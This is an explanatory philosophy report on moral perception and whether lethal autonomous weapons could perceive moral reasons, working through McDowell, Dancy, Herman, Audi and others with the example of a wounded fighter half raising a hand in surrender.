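# Moral Perception and Lethal Autonomous Weapons

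## What is moral perception, and why does it come up with autonomous weapons?

Moral perception, in the broad sense, is the ability to notice which facts of a situation matter morally and to see them as mattering. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and philosophers mostly discuss its role in ordinary life. Since 2015 it has also been part of the debate about autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Some philosophers hold that a decision to kill calls for moral perception and that no machine can have it.

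This report uses one example throughout. A wounded fighter sitting against a wall lets his rifle fall and half raises a hand. Across the street, an enemy soldier has him in her sights.

An observer of this scene might detect the movement, classify it as surrender, take the surrender as a reason not to shoot, or feel the weight of that reason. In ordinary English, "perceive" can refer to any of the four.

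Detecting means registering a physical change, such as an arm going up or a long object dropping to the ground. It doesn't require understanding what the change means. A pressure mine detects a footstep, and a camera with simple motion software would detect the fighter's arm going up. Smoke, darkness or a parked car can prevent detection, leaving the observer with nothing to interpret.

Classing the movement means putting it under a description, here "surrender". This is hard because a half-raised hand fits several descriptions. The man may be giving up, reaching for a grenade on his vest, waving to a friend in the next doorway, or flinching from the pain. The fallen rifle makes surrender more likely, and the wound may explain why the hand goes only halfway, but someone who saw only the arm could not tell. There is a fact about what the man is trying to do, so the observer can class the movement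 correctly or incorrectly. She can also class it without any interest in how he ought to be treated. For example, an intelligence analyst who reviews the footage a week later might correctly class the gesture as surrender and add it to a tally that his unit uses to estimate enemy morale.

The analyst and the soldier may agree that the man was surrendering, but the soldier must also let that fact count against pulling the trigger. To take a fact as a reason is to treat it as counting for or against an act, and an onlooker cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is doing this. A soldier may fail to shoot only because his rifle has jammed. Another may hold his fire because he has heard that headquarters gives a week's leave for every prisoner. He takes the surrender as a reason not to shoot, but the reason is one of self-interest and would vanish with the offer of leave. A soldier may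 also take the surrender as a moral reason not to shoot and still shoot, out of fear or because a sergeant orders it. Philosophers disagree about what taking a fact as a reason consists in (for example, a belief, a habit of attention or a disposition to act), and much of the disagreement about machines stems from this.

Feeling the weight of a reason, as a lurch in the stomach or a reluctance to pull the trigger, is different again. It requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like for the subject to be in a state. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, gives the example of a person who wakes up in a certain mood and craves coffee or wants to go back to bed. Each of these states has its own feel. People usually feel a reason when they take it as a reason, but the two can occur separately. A soldier who hasn't slept for thirty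 hours may hold her fire because a man is surrendering, yet feel nothing, while another soldier may feel intense pity and still fire.

A mind need not go through these four in order. An experienced soldier may see at once that a man is surrendering, without first seeing only an arm. The four are kept apart because the claim that "a machine cannot perceive what matters" means something different for each. Nobody doubts that a camera can detect an arm. It is largely an engineering question whether software could classify the gesture reliably, and mostly a philosophical one whether a machine could take the surrender as a reason or feel anything about it.

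### Moral considerations

The fact that the man is surrendering is a moral consideration, or moral reason, meaning a fact that counts morally for or against an action. Such considerations are often ordinary facts. Without using any moral vocabulary, a medic or a photographer could establish that the man is bleeding, has dropped his rifle, and is alone. According to the entry *Moral Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers who stress the correct perception of morally relevant facts tend to focus on facts that people can detect with their ordinary senses and powers of recognition.

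Such a fact becomes a consideration when it bears on some act, and it may bear on different acts in different ways. The man's wound is a reason not to shoot him and a reason to send for a medic. A red cross on his sleeve would also matter a good deal, but the colour of his boots is irrelevant.

A consideration also counts for or against a verdict without settling it by itself. The fact that a man is surrendering supports the conclusion that it would be wrong to shoot him, but other facts may be reasons for caution. If another fighter in the same street faked a surrender that morning, the soldier has a reason to keep her rifle up and order the surrendering man to crawl into the open, though that reason falls well short of justifying shooting him. So someone could notice every relevant fact and still have to work out what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects as implausible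 both the idea that moral reasoning is only getting the facts right and the idea that it is only applying the correct theory.

### Noticing what matters, and seeing wrongness

Writers use "moral perception" in two quite different senses. According to McGregor's *Making Sense of Moral Perception*, the philosopher Justin McBrayer named them the virtue sense and the epistemic sense in 2010.

In the virtue sense, moral perception is a practical skill. Martha Nussbaum, whose work McGregor uses to explain it, describes it as discerning "acutely and responsively" the ethically important features of one's situation. This is perception in the sense of understanding, since it connects a particular situation with a person's general beliefs about how to behave. It can be called "moral discernment". People have it in different degrees, and much of it seems to lie in where their attention goes. A soldier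 with good discernment notices a half-raised hand even when louder things are happening in the street. A soldier with little of it may have sharper eyesight and know the rules on surrender by heart, but he doesn't notice when they apply.

The epistemic sense concerns how people come to know that something is right or wrong. In this sense, moral perception means becoming aware of a moral property, such as wrongness, through a process like seeing or hearing. *Moral Perception*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who comes home, finds a stranger hurting an elderly person for fun, and immediately believes that the act is wrong. On one view, seeing the act justifies this belief, just as seeing a cat on the mat justifies believing that the cat is there. Some moral beliefs, on this view, are justified directly by sensory experience, without inference.

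A closely related claim is that the experience itself represents the wrongness of the act, along with the colours, shapes and sounds. From here on, "literal moral perception" refers to this claim. It is much stronger than the claim that people see acts which are in fact wrong, because someone could see a wrong act without seeing its wrongness. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, compares a person who sees a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty. His example of a wrong is a lie. We watch A take the change from a hundred-dollar bill, and then hear A tell B, who needs a small loan, that he has no more cash. We have certainly heard a lie, but it is a further question whether we have also perceived its wrongness. Audi thinks that we can and apparently often do, but he treats this view as something that needs a defence.

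Neither sense of the term implies the other. Even if literal moral perception never occurs, and people always see plain facts and then judge, some of them would still be far better than others at picking out the plain facts that matter. And if it does occur, it might do so only in glaring cases such as the stranger's cruelty, in which case it would be of little help with a gesture as faint as a half-raised hand.

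Timing also matters. The stranger is already hurting his victim when the witness walks in, whereas the soldier has not yet fired, so there is no wrongful shot for her to see. Jonathan Dancy, in a passage that McGregor quotes, raises this as a difficulty for perceptual accounts of moral knowledge in general, because people normally deliberate before they act, when there is "nothing yet to perceive". But the soldier can perceive the man, the rifle and the hand. She needs discernment in that second, so the virtue sense matters more than the epistemic one when the subject is weapons.

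### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets based on sensor input without a person approving each attack. Its appearance is irrelevant to the definition, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains, and it need not contain any artificial intelligence. A drone may not be autonomous, since a remote operator may make every decision about whom to attack. An autonomous weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor readings it treats as a target, is set beforehand, but the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade and still disagree about whether new rules should be binding.

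One system that already does this is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy and Royal Navy ships. In its automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, tracks them and fires without anyone approving each burst. Its target profile is roughly a fast object heading for the ship. Missiles cannot surrender, so detection and fairly crude classification are mostly enough against them. The wounded fighter is a different kind of problem, which arises when a weapon attacks people, or vehicles and buildings with people inside.

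The word "autonomous" has a weaker meaning here than in moral philosophy, where an autonomous agent governs itself by its own judgment. As Zárdai points out, the developers of these weapons do not want a machine that could choose its strategic objectives or change sides. They mean something closer to the US military's usage, in which an autonomous system can, once activated, select targets and fire at them without further intervention by an operator.

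International humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight, applies to these weapons as it does to any others. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law also prohibits attacks on anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight") through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act.

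The wounded fighter's position under these rules changes within a second or two. Suppose he was firing from a doorway a minute ago. The soldier could lawfully shoot at him then. If a family was sheltering in the room behind him, proportionality affected which weapon she could use, and a rifle shot might have been lawful where an artillery shell was not. Now he has dropped the rifle and is surrendering. He is still a uniformed member of the enemy's forces, so asking only whether he is a fighter or a civilian would give the same answer as before. But the soldier may no longer attack him, whether or not the family is there. Proportionality does not arise, because there is no lawful attack whose side effects she could weigh.

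Critics of autonomous weapons often start from this difficulty. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* summarises their view as a doubt that such systems will reliably tell fighters from civilians, or fighters who may be attacked from those who are hors de combat. In the four-part distinction, this is mostly a doubt about detecting and classing, which better sensors and software might remove.

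*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however much the technology improves. The paper is concerned with future systems, among which it does not count Phalanx. Its first objection is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. This objection relies on a premise, identified in the summary of the paper in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), that those who act in a war should be moral agents, able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them.

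The three philosophers did not commit themselves on what moral judgment requires. They named several candidates, among them phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, the capacity for reflective equilibrium (adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit together), and the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations. A weapon might classify every half-raised hand correctly and hold its fire every time someone surrendered. On the most natural reading of the last candidate, it would still lack that ability unless it also took the surrender as a reason not to shoot.

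## Must a moral agent perceive what matters, or can it follow rules?

Suppose two soldiers hold their fire when the wounded man half raises his hand. One sees a man giving up. The other has memorised rules that list the signs of surrender, so she checks off the fallen rifle and the hand and does what the rules require. If this always worked, a moral agent might need only good eyesight and good rules. Many philosophers deny that any set of rules could be good enough. They think discernment comes first, and rules are at best a rough record of what discerning people have noticed.

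Much of the dispute is about whether morality is codifiable, meaning that it can be stated in full as rules that take no further moral judgment to apply. Either half of this definition is easy to meet alone. "Do what is right" covers every case, but nobody can apply it without moral judgment. "Never shoot anyone with both hands above his head" takes hardly any judgment to apply, but it leaves out nearly all of morality, including the duty to spare a man who surrenders but can raise only one arm. Purves and colleagues argued against autonomous weapons on the ground that morality is not codifiable, but the philosophers who developed that claim were writing about people.

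### Seeing differently, behaving the same

The best-known example comes from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, which Ratajczyk (2023) quotes at length in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*. A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes rude and "always tiresomely juvenile". M behaves beautifully to D throughout, so nobody could guess her opinion. Then she reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous. She looks again, and gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. Murdoch lets us suppose that D has emigrated or died, so that the change must be in M's mind and not in D's behaviour.

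Murdoch thinks M has done something morally important, although an onlooker would have seen no difference in her conduct. M has managed what Murdoch calls "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality", and the main obstacle to it was M's ego. Christopher Cordner, whose reading Ratajczyk follows, adds that M doesn't notice any details she had missed before. D's accent and clothes are the same as ever, but M now classes them differently.

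The example is good evidence that there is more to moral life than conduct. It is weaker evidence that good conduct depends on good attention, since M behaved beautifully while she still thought D vulgar. Presumably she was relying on manners, which are close to a set of rules. A follower of Murdoch could answer that manners only cover the situations etiquette foresees. If D one day needs something else, a mother-in-law who sees only a silly girl will probably miss it. M's second view of D is also kinder than her first, but it is more accurate only if jealousy was distorting the first.

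In *Moral perception and particularity* (2010), an essay that first appeared in 1991, Lawrence Blum argues that moral philosophers had concentrated so heavily on rules, choice and obligation that they had lost sight of moral perception. He separates perceiving a situation from judging what to do in it. In one of his cases, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. Both see her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John may hold the same principles about helping as Joan does, and he may be just as willing to act on them. But nothing in the scene strikes him as calling for a decision, so he never considers whether to offer his seat, and better deliberation would not help him.

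The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this gives noticing too large a role. Vaccarino Bremner (2022) explains in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* that O'Neill treats noticing as a preliminary to practical judgment. Someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to step in, and practical judgment is about that act, which hasn't happened yet. Vaccarino Bremner replies that a person who sees the scene as "bullying" rather than "teasing" has already gone some way towards deciding. O'Neill is surely right that noticing doesn't settle what to do. But Blum's argument requires only that noticing be indispensable, and a preliminary step can be.

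### Why McDowell thinks that no code will do

The most influential argument against codes is in *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979). A kind person behaves kindly when and because the situation requires it, whereas a lioness defends her cubs by instinct. So the kind person must be able to tell when a situation requires kindness. McDowell calls this reliable sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity" and argues that virtue consists in it. He also thinks that no one can have it for one virtue alone. Sometimes a person's right matters most, even though respecting it will upset someone else. Someone who noticed only feelings would be gentle at the wrong moment, so reliable kindness also requires sensitivity to fairness and to whatever else might matter more than feelings.

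McDowell denies that any reasonably adult moral outlook can be written down as a set of rules. If what a kind person knows could be codified, each of her decisions could be deduced from a general principle and a fact about the situation. Perception would supply only the fact, and the principle would determine its moral significance. McDowell argues that however subtle the person who drew up the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen even if the kind person's outlook hadn't changed, because no formula could capture it.

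Instead of the formula, the virtuous person relies on a sense of which fact stands out. In McDowell's example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. He knows about both the party and the trouble, and either could move him. A code could tell him which to act on if it contained a fixed ranking of concerns, but McDowell thinks that no ranking holds for every situation. The virtuous person sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact. It silences the attractions of the party rather than outweighing them, so they give him no reason to go this time. A soldier with this kind of virtue would not weigh the surrendering man's life against the nuisance of guarding a prisoner.

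McDowell says that the idea of a complete code should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", and he cites Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. His longer argument is against the prejudice that anyone who goes on in the same way from case to case must be following a rule that someone could state. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a person who is told to keep adding 2 but writes 1004 and 1008 after 1000, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both our rule and his. Wright (2007) asks what kind of fact could already settle what a rule requires in a case that nobody has yet considered. McDowell's answer is that we rely on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, and that this does not make arithmetic any less sound. If so, a moral judgment that rests on a sense of similarity may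 also be fully rational, even if it follows no formula. This is a good defence of judgment without a formula, but it does not prove that every code fails.

Margaret Little (1997) develops the psychological side of this view. She points out that a virtuous person and one who lacks virtue may both believe that cruelty is bad, and may even agree about what a particular situation calls for. A written test on the treatment of prisoners might not distinguish them. Little thinks they differ in their "conceptual gestalts", or how they take in the situation as a whole. The virtuous person holds the belief about cruelty as part of a broad conception of how to live that nobody can codify, and in Little's view, seeing things this way guarantees that the person is moved to act.

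### Facts that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell, who tends not to call himself a particularist. Particularism is, broadly, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. Dancy's main argument for it is based on holism, the view that whether a fact is a reason for an act, against it, or neither depends on the context. He contrasts holism with atomism, his name for the assumption that if a fact is a reason in one case, it is a reason in the same direction in every case. He attributes this assumption to W. D. Ross, among others. Ross held in 1930 that there are several "prima facie duties", such as gratitude, each of which always counts in favour of an act, though another may count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with a funny remark. The fact that it's funny may be a reason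 to make it at a party, a reason not to make it at some other moment, and elsewhere no reason at all.

Suppose soldiers are about to force the door of a house, and one of them could shout first, which would alert whoever is inside. If a family is asleep there, the alert is a reason to shout, because it gives them time to get clear. If a gunman is holding hostages and has threatened to kill them when soldiers come, the alert is a reason to keep quiet. If the house is empty, it doesn't matter either way. A rule such as "alert people before you enter" would work well at the first house but get people killed at the second.

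An atomist will answer that the soldiers have misidentified the reason, which is really the safety of innocent people. That reason always favours whatever protects them, which is shouting at one house and silence at the other. This is a fair reply to the example, and Dancy would have to find cases in which the deeper reason also counts in different directions. Punishment is one candidate. Vaccarino Bremner reports Dancy's observation that causing someone pain is ordinarily wrong, may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment, and is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. But as the encyclopedia entry points out, holism is only the claim that any reason could count differently in some possible case. Certain facts could still count the same way every time they actually come up. So a holist could accept that a person's surrender is always a reason not to shoot him, and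 the soldier's card could be right about that much.

### Rules for noticing

Barbara Herman, a Kantian, tries to keep principles while making room for discernment. Kant's categorical imperative tests a maxim, roughly a person's own statement of what she means to do and why, by asking whether everyone could act on it. But one act fits many descriptions. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, which Vaccarino Bremner retells, a man pumping poisoned water into a house is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the people inside. Everyone could move an arm, so under that description his act passes. A soldier might similarly describe her shot as "engaging an enemy fighter" and leave out the raised hand. Applying Kant's test won't correct the omission, because the test applies only after she has chosen a description.

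Herman's solution is that discernment is indispensable but structured by "rules of moral salience", which people bring to a situation before they apply any principle. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives the form of such a rule as "x is morally salient", where x might be lying, stealing or helping someone. The rules direct attention and don't tell anyone what to do. Someone who has learned that deception is salient will notice that what she is about to say would deceive, and will know that she must include this in her description of the act. The categorical imperative applies only after this step. People absorb the rules through upbringing and moral training, so the rules may differ between cultures. They also have to be simple to direct attention, and Herman accepts that they leave out exceptions which a full judgment would have to consider.

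Tsu objects that no set of such rules could cover everything that might matter. He imagines a man who has promised his girlfriend that he will wear yellow shoelaces on their date. His shoelaces now matter, though no list of salient features would have included them. Similarly, the colour of a fighter's boots is irrelevant in the street, but it would matter if the two sides had agreed that men in brown boots could come out and collect the dead. Herman could answer that the rule about promises covers both cases, since anyone who takes promises seriously will attend to what was promised. Tsu replies that a tired man may take his promise seriously and still not notice his shoelaces. This shows that having the rule is not enough to make someone notice. But Herman's view depends more on the claim that the man couldn't see why shoelaces matter without some grasp of promising, and the example doesn't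 refute that.

Tsu also objects that the rules sometimes point to things that don't matter. Causing pain is usually salient, but the slight pain of a blood draw for a cholesterol test hardly is, and lying in a bluffing game is part of the game. Herman had already allowed for exceptions, so this objection counts mainly against her stronger claim that the rules "constitute the structure" of moral sensitivity. The weaker claim, that people mostly learn what to notice by learning such rules, still stands. Brewer (2001), in *Rethinking our Maxims*, agrees with Kantians of this kind that virtue requires internalised patterns of awareness, but thinks they have missed far-reaching implications of this point. *Mistakes We Make*, a 2002 dissertation, divides moral judgment into recognition, deliberation and decision, and counts principles among the things people need for recognition. If that is right,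 a person can discern what matters before she deliberates and still depend on rules, because the rules she has learned already shape what she notices.

In Vaccarino Bremner's own proposal, principles and perception influence each other. A principle directs a person's attention, and a case that fits the principle badly may lead that person to revise it. For example, an army might teach recruits that surrender means raised hands, then widen the definition after a patrol shoots a man who could raise only one hand.

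Most philosophers who rely on principles have agreed that people need judgment as well. Brad Hooker, who thinks that an act is wrong if the best set of rules would forbid it, says that working out whether a rule applies can take attention to detail, sensitivity, imagination and interpretation. Ross holds that when two prima facie duties conflict, a person can only study the situation until she forms a considered opinion about which is more pressing, and that this is "never more" than an opinion. Samuel Scheffler argues that using even a complete decision procedure for morality would require moral sensitivity, perception and judgment.

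### A rule for applying the rule

The general argument behind remarks like Scheffler's is that any rule for applying a rule must itself be applied. Suppose the soldier's card reads "Do not shoot a person who is surrendering." She has to tell who is surrendering, so someone adds a second rule that a person surrenders when he drops his weapon and raises his hands. Now she has to tell whether a half-raised hand is a raised one. A third rule might count a hand as raised once it is level with the shoulder, but then she has to decide how to treat a man who has slumped sideways down the wall. Kant made this point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) and concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. McDowell adds in a note that if an argument about a hard case ends in a general formula, the formula will contain terms that produce hard cases of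 their own.

The regress is genuine, but it shows only that anyone who uses a rule must at some point apply it without consulting another rule, not that this last step takes moral discernment. Anyone with normal eyesight can tell whether a hand is level with a shoulder, and McDowell himself thinks that even adding 2 depends on a sense of similarity that no rule supplies. The third rule fails because it gives the wrong answer for a man with a broken collarbone. That is McDowell's earlier complaint about codes, and the regress does not support it.

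Together, though, the two arguments present a dilemma for anyone writing a code of rules. People need moral judgment to apply rules written in moral terms. The proportionality rule, for example, requires an officer to decide when civilian harm is "excessive". Anyone can apply rules written in physical terms, but those rules will sometimes give the wrong result. How often they would do so is an empirical question, and the answer could vary a good deal between kinds of situations.

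### What generalists say in reply

Generalists think that morality depends on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy sets out one of their arguments before trying to answer it. According to this argument, rightness and wrongness are peculiar properties that an act can have only through its relation to some principle. If it is wrong to shoot this man, something about the act makes it wrong, and the same thing ought to count against any similar act. On this view, a good judge knows the relevant principles and can see how they apply to the case.

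This doesn't commit generalists to the view that soldiers could act well just by following rules on a card. The more recent of the two encyclopedia entries distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people can use to decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" states what success on the stock market consists in, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. Similarly, morality could have a complete and true standard even if every usable guide to it were rough. The entry adds that a guide may be useful even if it takes judgment to apply. *Virtues and rules* describes the attack on "algorithmic" or "mechanical" ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy, but the attack fails as a criticism of Hooker or Ross.

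Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defended generalism in 2006 by appealing to the abilities of wise people. As Tsu reconstructs the argument, practically wise people reliably notice the facts that matter, even though their minds are as limited as anyone else's. They could not be so reliable if the number of features that might matter were infinite or too large to track. The number must therefore be manageable, so principles could list the features. McKeever and Ridge accept Dancy's holism and include the context in the principle. For example, a promise is a reason to do what one promised unless someone extracted it by force, though a forced promise not to harm the innocent still gives a reason to keep it.

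Tsu thinks that such lists will grow too long, because promises to kill a friend's enemy and to strangle a neighbour's cat each need their own exception. McKeever and Ridge could cover both by saying that promises to do something immoral don't count. That keeps the list short, but "immoral" is a moral term, so people again need judgment to apply it. The original argument also has a gap. A limited mind must have a limited means of recognising what matters, but that means might be a trained habit rather than a list.

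Pekka Väyrynen, in his work on what he calls usable moral principles, defends a more modest role for principles that doesn't require morality to be codifiable. On his account, principles are hedged, so they hold where the point behind them is present and have exceptions where it is missing. For instance, the protection of people who surrender plausibly rests on their having given up the fight. Someone who understands this can see why a faked surrender is different without having memorised an exception for it. Väyrynen argues that accepting a principle in this way shapes which reasons a conscientious person responds to, so it can contribute to a reliable strategy for acting well even though it doesn't supply a verdict in every case.

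Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue from the way people learn moral words. A child hears "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it, mostly correctly, to acts nobody has discussed with her. They infer that the acts must have something in common that she has learned to recognize, since otherwise she would be guessing. McDowell describes much the same facts but concludes that a few examples and some talk about them can sharpen a person's sense of similarity, and that supposing she has discovered a hidden formula only makes her success harder to explain.

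The two sides agree on more than it might seem, because a person can learn a pattern that nobody can state. Children learn to speak grammatically long before they can state a rule of grammar, and linguists still haven't written down the whole grammar of English. Paul Churchland, whose account Tsu discusses, suggests that the brain stores moral concepts as prototypes, each a cluster of features that typical cases more or less share. A new case can then count as an instance because it is close enough to the typical ones, even if there is no single feature they all share. Jackson and his colleagues reply that having enough of the typical features is itself a common pattern, though a long-winded one. Tsu objects that such a pattern would not explain why some cases are more typical than others. Either way, McDowell's arguments don't rule out a pattern. Most philosophers accept that two situations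 can't differ morally without differing in some other respect. If they are right, some true generalisations link plain facts to moral verdicts. But these may be very long and full of irrelevant detail, and both sides generally agree that such generalisations wouldn't count as principles.

### Is discernment necessary for moral agency?

McDowell and Little hold that virtue consists in discernment, but moral agency requires less than virtue. A careless soldier is still a moral agent, which is why others can blame her for failing to notice that a man was surrendering. Their arguments support at most the claim that a moral agent must have some capacity for discernment. The same is true of Murdoch's argument. Her character M was presumably a moral agent even while she thought D vulgar, since she could criticise herself and look again.

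If Dancy is right, discernment is necessary even in easy cases, because a person can't rely on any principle to tell her which way a fact counts. Herman also thinks discernment is necessary, because people with no sense of what is salient would have nothing to deliberate about, but she thinks much of that sense comes from rules that parents and teachers can pass on. McKeever and Ridge agree that wise people need to notice the facts that matter, but they think principles could in the end specify which facts those are, and that a person who knew all the principles and could recognise every feature in them would need no further ability. Nobody has a complete list of these principles yet, so for now their wise person relies on discernment about as heavily as Dancy's does. Discernment would be useful but unnecessary only if morality could be fully codified in rules that work without further moral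 judgment, and neither Herman nor Väyrynen claims that it can.

Even a discerning person still has to work out what to do, and sometimes there is no time for that. Tsu, who denies that rules govern moral perception, grants that rules which sum up past judgments are useful in emergencies. A soldier with a second to decide may do better with her card than with her own unsteady judgment. Whether she is then exercising moral agency seems to depend on why she follows it. If she follows it because she doesn't want to kill helpless people, and would disregard it to spare a man who plainly couldn't raise his arms, she is still using discernment. She is only obeying if she would follow the card whatever its instructions were.

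## Do we literally see that an act is wrong?

However much discernment depends on rules, it rarely feels like applying them. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined rounding a corner and finding young hoodlums who pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You don't have to work out that this is wrong, he wrote, because "you can see that it is wrong". He went on to argue that the observer's upbringing and psychology are enough to explain her reaction, without supposing that she perceives a moral fact. Other philosophers think that people do see wrongness, and the burning cat has become a standard example.

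The word "see" is little evidence that we literally perceive wrongness. People also say they see that an argument is invalid, and Väyrynen (2017) points out in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that a scientist may talk of seeing a proton when all she sees is a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber. An experience's content is roughly how the world would have to be for the experience to be accurate, and on the literal view, that content can include moral properties such as wrongness. If a white cup looks red to you under a red lamp, your experience is inaccurate. Similarly, if your experience of the hoodlums has wrongness in its content, and burning the cat is for some reason permissible, your visual experience is inaccurate as well as your moral judgment. Preston Werner, one of the main defenders of this view, himself calls it "quite ambitious" in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* (2023).

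Both sides accept that it takes training to recognise wrong acts, and that seeing such an act feels different to someone who finds nothing wrong with it. Väyrynen therefore separates a person's overall experience from the perceptual experience that is one part of it. Someone who hears strange noises while walking through a dark forest may feel frightened. Her fear is part of her overall experience, but she doesn't hear it. The dispute is about whether the wrongness of burning the cat is part of perceptual experience, like the noises, or only part of the overall experience, like the fear.

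### Same scene, different experience

Philosophers who accept literal moral perception have mostly just defended it against objections. The main positive argument uses a method that Susanna Siegel developed for other properties beyond colour, shape and motion. After someone learns to recognise pine trees, they seem to look different to her, even though the same colours and shapes reach her eyes as before. Siegel explains this by saying that only the later experience represents the trees as pines. If no other explanation is better, people can literally see the property of being a pine tree.

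Werner applied this method to morality. One person rarely provides a clear before-and-after comparison, so he compared two people. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, both come upon a father hugging his child. One has ordinary emotional responses and feels warmth, while the other has a disorder of empathy and feels nothing. Werner argues that the best explanation of this difference is that only the first person perceives the goodness of the hug.

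Väyrynen rejects the argument, but he independently came up with a similar pair of observers, Norma and Alex. They watch the hoodlums burn the cat and attend to the same things. The act immediately strikes Norma as bad, and it revolts her. Alex feels no revulsion and has to work out that the act is bad. He can tell from the cat's cries and movements that it is suffering, and he has learned the relevant moral norms. There is a fair case that Norma perceives the badness. Her reaction more or less reliably goes with bad acts, she would not easily have had it if the hoodlums had been doing something harmless, and it leads her to moral beliefs much more spontaneously than Alex reaches his.

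However, Norma and Alex differ in emotion by design, so emotion alone may explain why their experiences differ. Hutton (2023) argues in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that, by Werner's own standards, the argument doesn't rule this out. It is also possible that Alex perceives the badness and merely fails to respond to it, since his eyes and ears work normally, in which case he and Norma perceive exactly the same things.

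### Seeing wrongness through the facts

Audi makes a weaker claim. He agrees that people don't see wrongness the way they see colours, but he thinks they can see it by seeing the facts that make an act wrong. Suppose you watch a man slash the tyres of someone else's car. If you know whose car it is and have some idea why that matters, you see a wrong by seeing the slashing. In Audi's terms, colours and shapes are "perceptual", and wrongness is merely "perceptible", because we perceive it only by perceiving something else. But few people would deny that we see trees, even though we see them only by seeing their colours and shapes.

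A dog could see the slashing too, so moral perception must involve something more. For Audi, it is a felt sense of wrongness, which might be disapproval, revulsion, or just an impression that something doesn't fit. If a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him, an onlooker's sense of wrongness merges with the sight of the tea and the hand. She doesn't infer it from anything. Audi thinks something similar may happen even in children who do not yet have moral concepts. A small child might be disturbed to see someone give medicine to a feverish boy and none to an equally feverish girl.

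Audi compares this with seeing that someone is furious. We see it by seeing a red face and hearing screams, and it would be odd to insist that we never perceive anger. Antti Kauppinen, who reviewed Audi's book *Moral Perception* in 2013, replies that a furious expression manifests the anger, whereas the wrongness depends on the facts about the tyres. In general, we can't perceive one thing just by perceiving what it depends on. A man's anger depends on his brain activity, but you can't see that he is angry by looking at a brain scan. Audi asks why perception should work only through a thing's effects and never through its grounds. That is a reasonable question, but he still needs to explain why we can perceive wrongness through its grounds when we can't perceive anger through a brain scan. Kauppinen also suspects that the felt sense of wrongness is simply an emotion.

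### Causes and looks

Justin McBrayer, who distinguished the two senses of "moral perception", has answered two objections to the literal claim. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, gives his formulation of the causal objection, which is roughly this:

1. To perceive a property, a person must be in appropriate causal contact with it.
2. People are never in appropriate causal contact with moral properties.
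3. So people cannot perceive moral properties.

McBrayer replies that premise 2 fails on each of three popular views about what moral properties are. If wrongness is a natural property, people are in contact with it just as they are with chairs and cars. If wrongness resembles colour, other features of the act need only cause the experience of wrongness, just as other features of a chair cause people to see it as brown. And if wrongness is a non-natural property, it still can't vary unless the natural facts vary, so anyone in causal contact with those facts has a non-accidental connection to the wrongness.

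The last of these replies weakens premise 1 by requiring a non-accidental connection instead of a causal one. It also assumes that people can see a property by seeing the facts it depends on, which Kauppinen doubts. Audi is content to say that the underlying facts cause the perception. When he recognises Rosaria at an airport, her colour and shape are the main cause of the recognition, rather than the property of being Rosaria, but he still sees her.

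The "looks" objection is about justification:

1. Perception can justify moral beliefs only if wrongness and other moral properties have a characteristic look.
2. They don't have one.
3. So perception cannot justify any moral belief.

McBrayer considers several meanings of "look". The one he thinks most favourable to the objection is the way a thing normally resembles other things. He replies that premise 1 is false on this meaning, because people can see that a rattlesnake and a loaded gun are both dangerous even though the two don't resemble each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he leaves out the meaning critics probably intend, which is what it is like to see something. Red has a look in this sense, and perhaps pine trees do too. Defenders of literal moral perception have yet to describe such a look for wrongness, and it is hard to think of one that burning a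 cat shares with lying about the change from a hundred-dollar bill. The example of danger may not help much, since people might be judging very quickly that the snake and the gun are dangerous, rather than seeing it.

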